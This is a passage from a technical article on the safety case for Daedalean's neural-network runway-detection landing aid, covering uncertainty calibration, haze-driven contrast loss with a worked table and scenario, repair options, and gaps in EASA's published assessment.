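If the network's predicted uncertainty were accurate, about 68 per cent of the errors would fall within one predicted standard deviation. On unfamiliar runways, the network was much less accurate and its predicted uncertainty was far too low. This underestimate also weakens the monitor, because one of its three checks relies on the predicted uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways, and suggest more data, a simpler model or stronger alterations to the training images.

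Until then, the developer could restrict the ODD to runways on which the network has been tested. This would be unusually easy to enforce by leaving untested runways out of the system's database, because the system gives no guidance for a runway that is missing from it.

The filter and tracker remove some of the remaining errors, but probably fewer than calculated. Suppose the detector misses the runway in one image out of ten. Over five minutes, the chance of losing track is about 1.6 per cent if the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, and about 1 in 6 million if it drops it after ten. Balduzzi and colleagues assume for this calculation that misses are independent, but the extractor errors they measured stayed correlated for about 3 seconds, or 18 images. If the detector's misses are similarly correlated, ten in a row are far more likely than calculated, and a patch of haze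 could easily cause them.

### A patch of haze

The OD allows flights in visibility as low as 4 km, and the ODD requires an image contrast of at least 25. These limits sound compatible, but haze removes more contrast the farther away the runway is. If C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d the distance to the runway and V the visibility, the remaining contrast is roughly

C = C₀ · e^(−3d/V)

This uses the common definition of visibility, the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. Suppose the runway crop has a contrast of 70 in clear air and the aircraft flies at 80 knots.

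| Visibility | Contrast at 2 NM | Distance at which contrast reaches 25 | Time with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 4 | 0.74 NM | 20 s |
| 5 km | 8 | 0.93 NM | 28 s |
| 7 km | 14 | 1.30 NM | 45 s |
| 11 km | 25 | 2 NM | 76 s |

On these assumptions, a pilot could be well inside the operational domain and still have guidance for only a quarter of the planned time, which a list of separate ranges cannot show.

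Suppose an aircraft is 1.2 NM from the runway in visibility of 15 km, with working guidance and a contrast of 45. Smoke from a burning field then drifts across the approach, reducing the visibility to 5 km and the contrast to 18. The following sequence is illustrative, but uses the published limits and checks.

1. **Detection.** The contrast check rejects each new image. The position check finds nothing wrong, because the aircraft is where it should be. The uncertainty score would probably rise too.
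2. **Change of mode.** After six rejected images in a row, which takes one second, the system removes the guidance. The aircraft has flown 41 metres in that time, while the filter estimated its position from its earlier movement. A tone sounds and the display shows "Guidance off: low image contrast. Fly visually."
3. **Pilot's procedure.** The pilot looks outside. If the runway is in sight, the pilot continues the approach visually, and otherwise climbs away.
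4. **No automatic return.** At 0.93 NM, the contrast rises above 25 again because the runway is closer. The guidance stays off until the next approach, since its return would draw the pilot's eyes back to the display 28 seconds before it was due to end anyway.
5. **Recording.** The system saves the images from 15 seconds before the alarm to 15 seconds after it, together with the contrast values, the network's hidden outputs and the GPS track.

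The contrast check matters here because hardly any published evidence shows how the uncertainty score performs in haze. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the score on image crops that contained no runway. At their chosen threshold, it seems to have accepted 96.4 per cent of the real runways, and 98.6 per cent of the crops it accepted showed a runway. The real runways it rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see. This suggests that the score would respond to haze, but does not show how reliably.

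Every alarm should trigger a recording, even if storage is short. For systems with limited storage, EASA suggests saving only the outputs, or only situations in which the system is very uncertain or disagrees with another sensor. In this event, the system would display no output to save, and its uncertainty might not be high enough to trigger a recording.

#### Choosing the repair

The engineers can run the saved images through the network and compare its results with the GPS track. If the network was accurate at a contrast of 18, the limit of 25 may be too strict. Balduzzi and colleagues give that limit as a sample requirement and do not report how errors grow as contrast falls. The developer could then test a lower limit on many hazy approaches and extend the ODD without retraining.

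If the network was wrong, the monitor worked correctly, and the better fix is to narrow the OD. The ODD already excludes such images. The pilot's handbook could state that guidance from 2 NM needs a visibility of about 11 km, and that at 5 km visibility, guidance is available only from about 0.9 NM. Many airports report visibility, so pilots can often tell before the approach how far out guidance will start.

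Retraining would take much longer. If 20 aircraft each made two approaches a day, and 3 per cent of these were in haze, they would record about 1.2 hazy approaches a day and need more than two years to collect 1,000. Adding artificial haze to existing images would be quicker but, like simulated fog, less convincing. Physics also limits what retraining can achieve, because at 2 NM in 4 km visibility only about 6 per cent of the contrast remains, and the runway's edges may disappear in the camera's noise.

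If the recordings instead showed large errors at a contrast of 30, the component would be failing inside its ODD. The developer should then raise the limit immediately, perhaps to 35, and retrain the network before lowering it again.

### What the published case left undone

EASA's version skips several objectives of the trustworthiness analysis. It does not set thresholds for monitoring the system in service, assess ethical questions or describe how users contributed to the design. It explains how Daedalean protects its stored data and training process, but not how someone might mislead the camera, for instance with false runway markings. It also concludes that no additional safety risk mitigation is necessary, on the assumption that all the other objectives can be fully met, although the FAA project did not complete the work.

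The most serious gap is the missing test set. Balduzzi and colleagues left it out because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have required too much time and money. They used the validation set instead, but they had already used it to choose between versions of the network, so the measured errors may be too low. According to EASA's entry for this objective, a summary document records the performance on the test set, which suggests that a test took place, but the entry gives no figure.

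The data did not cover the whole domain either. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided the position parameters into 1,000 combinations, about 700 contained images. Many of the empty combinations represent dangerous flight situations, such as approaching at a sharp angle when already close to the runway. Pilots have good reason not to fly these situations to collect data, but wrong guidance in them could do harm.

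Other parts existed only in the design. The monitor meant to report a loss of guidance was not ready, and the analysts drew fault trees for only two of the failure conditions. The flight-test software did not meet DO-178C, and the networks ran on an ordinary, uncertified graphics processor. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) now includes a public appendix on the difficulties of making such processors comply with aviation rules.

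In an undated roadmap, Daedalean planned to have the landing guidance certified to level C as a pilot aid in 2023. It planned to upgrade the certification to level B in 2024 for emergency landings in which the system controls the aircraft directly.
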